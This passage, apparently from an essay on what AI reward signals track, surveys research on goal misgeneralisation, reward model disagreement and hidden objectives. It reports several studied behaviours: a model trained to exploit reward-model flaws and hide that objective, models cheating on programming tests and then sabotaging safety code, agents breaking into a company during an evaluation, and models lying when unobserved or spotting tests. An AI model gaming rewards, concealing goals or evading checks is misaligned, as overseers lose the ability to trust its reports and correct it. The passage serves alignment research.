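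If the moral component reached the rating only through the altered layer, reversing it would produce g − c × m, which is as distorted as before. Reversing it instead reduced the distortion, which suggests that the reversed component cancels moral information arriving by other routes. The experiment also doesn't rule out a small component of general approval that all three concepts share.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the entanglement comes from the many uses of the word "good" in training text. It also appears in models trained only to predict text, so it doesn't require RLHF. But later training can change it a lot. In one layer of Mistral Small 24B, instruction training changed the correlation between moral and grammatical positions by 1.07, which is possible only if the correlation switched sign.

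The same kind of interference could affect a judge that applies a rubric. It might mark a clear answer about poisons as hard to follow because the subject is unpleasant. An engineer searching for the judge's concept of clarity could then find a direction that met all four constraints but still mixed clarity with morality. The remedy is to vary one kind of goodness while holding the others fixed, as Cho and colleagues did with their sentences.

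### A direction that controls choices

Ratings of grammar or kindness don't show what a model would choose. Researchers need interventions as well as correlations to identify a feature that guides choice. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates this approach with a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when a picture, or a text in any of several languages, referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, which suggests that it didn't represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. When Templeton's team amplified it, the model brought the bridge into answers about unrelated subjects, including fast food.

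Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied similar tests to value. They offered a model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it completed. From many choices they calculated a utility for each task, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations as it read each task alone. Nobody had labels for the model's values, so its choices supplied them. The probe's weights define a direction, which the paper calls the preference vector.

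The researchers asked whether this direction predicted preferences, changed when the preferences changed, and affected choices. On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B. The predictions were almost as good when entire topics were left out. Similar probes trained on a separate model that only encodes a text's content did worse, so the probe was probably not just detecting a task's topic.

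To test whether the scores changed with the persona, the researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics and gave Gemma text in which it had already carried out the task. Under Gemma's default persona, a helpful assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. The probe based on content alone still scored the harmful versions lower under that prompt.

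In a causal test, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on which task the vector was added to. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths to display after seeing the results, but the effect is far too large for that choice to explain. They report this steering only for Gemma.

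The preference vector meets the constraints on ranking and guiding choice better than anything CCS found. Its opposite direction also behaves as "bad" should, since pushing a task that way makes the model avoid it. The evidence that the vector responds to reasons is weaker. The probe tracked changes in preference when a prompt included "you adore cheese", but that gives the model a preference without a reason for it. A more direct test would give the model evidence that a task was pointless or would hurt someone, and check whether the score fell before the model chose.

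The direction also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained the probe only on choices between tasks. The model in its default persona may prefer saying true things, or the direction may partly reflect what a good assistant would say. Either way, someone looking for a representation of truth by finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones might find a preference instead.

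It is also unclear whose preferences the direction represents. The evil character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant's choices predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. Steering along the assistant's direction changed the choices of all six other personas, and in open-ended conversation it seemed to make the evil character more evil. Steering could also make the model choose tasks that its persona prompt opposed, which suggests that the direction does not stand for obedience to the prompt. The overlap between personas is only partial, and each probe is biased towards the persona it was trained on.

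The result resembles Moral Twin Earth inside a single network. A direction with much the same role in choice responds to harmless tasks under one persona and to harmful ones under another. On Boyd's theory, the direction stands for whatever property regulates it, which might be a different property under each persona. If the direction really had the normative role of "better", Wedgwood could say that it stands for the same relation under both personas and that the evil persona is wrong about which tasks are better. An expressivist would say that the two personas simply have opposed preferences. All three views are compatible with every measurement that Gilg and colleagues made.

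## Experiments that separate properties which coincided in training

When two properties always occurred together in training, researchers can find out which one a system's behaviour follows by testing it on cases that have one property but not the other. Suppose the company trains a reward model only on the 930 pairs in which the more helpful answer is also longer and more confident. It then collects 100 new pairs in which the more helpful answer is shorter and more hesitant. If the reward model scores the more helpful answer higher in 95 of the new pairs, its scores cannot depend mainly on length or confidence. If it does so in only 5, its scores cannot depend mainly on helpfulness.

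A result near 50 would be harder to interpret. The network might respond to both properties, or the new answers might be so unfamiliar that its scores track neither. The method works best when a system stays competent in the new situation, so that it clearly succeeds at one thing while failing at another.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent always started on the left, with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. Because the coin was always at the end, training did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end of the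 level. This ambiguity became harmful once the coin was moved.

When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

An agent that ignores coins will still hit many of them by accident, so the result needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, and a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters. In one level it kept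 jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Someone who knew only the 59 per cent figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing coins but wasn't very good at reaching them.

"Getting to the end" could mean running to the right or running to the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these two by making the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the policy tracked movement to the right, while the value function tracked closeness to the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

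A high estimate at a wall without a coin does not by itself show that the value function is about the wall. The function may be about future reward, as its role suggests, in which case the estimate is wrong.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour affected its behaviour more than shape did. Whether the agent misgeneralised depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training rewards are consistent with both.

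### How many separating cases are enough

The obvious remedy is to vary the properties separately during training as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. In that case, it was enough that the end of the level no longer reliably marked the coin's position, and the training levels did not have to look like the test levels.

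Later work shows that a few separating cases may not be enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one kind, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1 per cent of the training mazes was enough.

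They also prove that training can fail to single out the cheese when only a small share of mazes separate it from the corner. Suppose that the best possible mouse earns 1 in every maze, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns 1 in the other 99 per cent and at worst 0 in that 1 per cent, so it averages at least 0.99. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce either mouse.

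Their remedy is to change the training objective to minimising the agent's worst-case regret. Regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus the agent's return. A second program, the adversary, searches for the mazes with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. Against the mouse that heads for the corner, the adversary would choose only from the 1 per cent of mazes where that fails, and the average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1. An agent that comes within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret must therefore also come within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of these mazes.

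That guarantee assumes an ideal adversary. The adversaries used in the experiments made the mice more reliable in most cases, but worked poorly when mazes that separated the properties were very rare. In the third and most complicated kind of maze, one adversary did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the achievable reward were inaccurate.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in the cases that separate the properties, but the company's ratings are often wrong in those cases. Among the thousand rated pairs, an adversary would find 70 that distinguish helpfulness from confident length, and the rater favoured the more helpful answer in only 40 of them. Extra training on all 70 would teach the network her 30 mistakes along with her 40 good judgements.

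One could instead ask a person which property matters. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, let an agent explore 50 of the new CoinRun levels without reward. The company's algorithm then produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training. One agent pursued the average of the two hypotheses. For another agent, a person chose which of two pictures showed the right kind of success.

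| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The last agent also practised in the new levels, which the ordinary one did not, so the human choice may not explain the whole improvement. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. Still, the design shows that a single choice between two pictures is enough to decide between two candidate properties. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the right property is one of the two.

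### Reward models that part company

Researchers can also run the test on reward models, by training many of them on the same preferences and seeing where they diverge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the random choices, which gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. On comparisons between an assistant's answers, the largest models had an average accuracy of 69.2 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so accuracy, the usual measure, barely distinguished them.

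When a language model wrote 16 new answers to a prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers highest more than half the time. This alone is weak evidence that the reward models were not interchangeable, since several of the answers may have been about equally good. But the other reward models also gave each top answer a lower score than the model that had ranked it first, and the scores from models with a different pretraining run were significantly lower. The disagreement grew when a policy was trained on one reward model's scores.

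Combining several reward models reduces the damage from errors that only one of them makes, but not from errors they share. If they all measured length, for example, they would give the same rankings, so combining their scores would not help. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even with combined scores, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants overused stock formats.

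In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences systematically. They had ten published reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary, which gave about 256,000 replies for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. One small Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" near the top, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and many slurs, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

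Some of the results suggest unexpected candidate properties. Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, and for some models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Both small models also gave very low scores to certain words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear more often in the answers that raters reject, so a reward model learns to penalise the word along with the abuse. When a rater marks down answers for being hateful, her low marks also coincide with mentions of the people in those answers, unless she also sees enough harmless answers about the same people.

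The scores for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever were not opposites either. Many tokens scored poorly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and the invented word "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. This makes sense if the score measures how suitable a reply is, rather than how good the thing it names is.

One-word replies are unlike most of the answers reward models are trained on, so these rankings are better evidence of how the models score unusual replies than of what determines their scores for ordinary ones. However, Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer replies.

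### What the starting network contributes

To test whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was a quirk of two models, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern achieving one's own aims, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships with others. Across the same ten reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words before they were turned into reward models.

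The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through some 77,000 comparisons. In their other runs, the difference became small only after about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then both models still differed from one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

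This is better evidence than the earlier studies gave that the preferences did not determine which property the scores track, because training on the same data moved both networks in the same direction but did not remove the difference between them. It also fits Turner's claim that the effect of reward depends on the network being trained.

Disagreement between reward models trained on the same marks is a problem for the view that a reward model's score is about the rater's judgement, which was the best of the three candidates by Boyd's test. Suppose one of two such models scores "freedom" above "love" and the other does the reverse. If both scores are about what the raters would prefer, and the raters do prefer one of the two words, then one model is mistaken. But the raters may never have compared the two words, or anything much like them. A causal theorist could say that the marks still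 set a standard for such cases, or that training left the matter open and each network filled the gap from its pretraining. The second option seems closer to what happened, but it means that the score is about the rater's judgement only over a limited range of answers.

### Habits and the thing they have in common

These experiments all start from systems whose training left open, by accident or by a simple design, which property the system would track. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about the training then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

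The training procedure in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* can also test which of two things the model learned. According to published notes on the paper, the researchers began with invented documents, written like ordinary articles, that described 52 flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and left out the other 5. The model's behaviour on those 47 fits two explanations. It might have learned 47 separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or it might have learned to do whatever reward models score highly.

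The model practised exploiting 47 of the 52 flaws, so its behaviour on the other 5 can show whether it learned 47 separate habits or a general disposition to please reward models. Separate habits would give it no reason to exploit flaws it had never practised exploiting, but it did exploit such flaws, which fits the general disposition.

Some invented numbers show how much such a result can count for. Suppose a model with 47 separate habits would show each of the 5 unpractised behaviours with a probability of 0.1, simply because models sometimes do such things, and a model that does what reward models like would show each with a probability of 0.7. If the model shows 4 of the 5, the general disposition makes that result

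(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) ≈ 800

times as likely as the list of habits does. The calculation treats the 5 behaviours as independent, which exaggerates the figure if they resemble one another or resemble something the model had practised.

The model had read about all 52 flaws, so it might simply have been doing whatever its documents often mentioned. To test this, the researchers described new flaws in the prompt and compared the model's response with its response to descriptions of biases unrelated to reward models. The model acted more on the descriptions of reward models. If it were merely copying what it had read, it should have treated the two kinds of description alike.

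This case is quite different from CoinRun, where the agent could learn to run right without representing rewards at all. The language model changed its behaviour when it learned something new about reward models, so it must have used some representation of what they favour. In that respect it resembles Williams's Sally, whose judgements about particular acts depend on a general idea of wrongness and change with her evidence. For the language model, the general idea is approval by a reward model.

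Because researchers built this model to have the disposition, the study shows that a language model can acquire it but provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces it. The test also doesn't separate closely related properties, since "what reward models like", "what whoever grades me likes" and "what gets an AI system a high score" would give the same result for every flaw in the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which lets other researchers try to separate these properties. Outside such deliberately built models, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less in stealing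 the answers.

### One rewarded act under two descriptions

Researchers can also leave the rewarded behaviour unchanged and change how the prompt describes it. Tan and colleagues tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025). In their simplest experiment, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on this data would normally pick up both habits. The researchers added an instruction to the training prompts saying that the model always speaks Spanish, then removed it after training. The model then wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The instruction already explained the Spanish, so the model learned only the capitals as a general habit.

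In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a more worrying case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to passing tests. It sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research, and it cooperated with people who had harmful aims.

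When the researchers repeated the training, their only change was to tell the model in the prompt that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, for instance because it would help the engineers understand their training environments. The model still cheated almost every time, and the rewards were the same, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

In both versions of the training, each rewarded act was a way of passing the tests. In the first version it also went against what the engineers wanted, while in the second the engineers had allowed it. If the reward made some more general behaviour likelier, that could be "break the rules when it pays" in the first version and "do what the prompt permits" in the second. These would lead the model to act very differently once the programming tasks were over. The same reward for the same code strengthened different things because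 the model had read a different sentence beforehand, which bears on what "this" refers to in Barlassina and Hayward's "more of this!"

Tan and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation, which is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less in general. On this account, a model trained with a prompt that permits cheating just learns less about how to behave without the prompt, rather than learning a different property. Both accounts predict the drop in bad behaviour, but only the different-property account predicts that the model will become more inclined to follow *other* unusual permissions. Testing for that could distinguish them.

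An engineer cannot tell what a system will learn from a reward just by knowing which act the reward follows. A theory that uses past rewards to determine the content of a value signal would also have to include how the system represented the situation when those rewards arrived.

### Rivals that survive the tests

A divergence test can only compare properties that somebody has thought of. The permeable-wall test in CoinRun distinguished running right from running to the wall, but the agent might have been running away from its starting point, which was always on the left. Starting the agent in the middle of a level would test that. Some other property will also fit the results of that test, although networks are biased towards simple functions, which makes the most contrived, grue-like properties unlikely.

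Behaviour may also follow several properties at once. Even the CoinRun agent that had only ever seen coins at the end of a level missed fewer of them than it would have done if coins had been invisible to it, so the coin may have had a slight pull. With a mixture, the result of a test can depend on how far apart the properties are. Suppose that a reward model's score is

0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × length,

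with both measured in suitable units. If one answer is 1 unit more helpful and 2 units shorter than another, its score is higher by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If it is 3 units shorter, its score is lower by 0.2. A hundred test pairs of the first kind would suggest that the reward model follows helpfulness, and a hundred of the second kind that it follows length. Engineers would have to vary the size of the difference to discover that it follows both.

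If a system can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not represent its behaviour elsewhere. CoinRun agents could not do this, but a language model trained on text about evaluations might, and the model in Anthropic's study had been trained to hide its objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal states or training data, did not.

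Some properties are especially hard to separate. Steven Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying. Adding more varied examples, which worked for the coin, does not help here. If the reward depends only on what evaluators can observe, a lie that nobody notices earns at least as much as the truth. Engineers could try to separate the two by asking an assistant about something they have secretly checked, so that they can detect a lie the assistant expects to go unnoticed. The test works only if the assistant believes that nobody will find out. If it suspects a trap, it should answer honestly whether it is averse to lying or only to getting caught. Probes might reveal such a suspicion, provided that the engineers can distinguish it from everything else the network represents when it reads a question.
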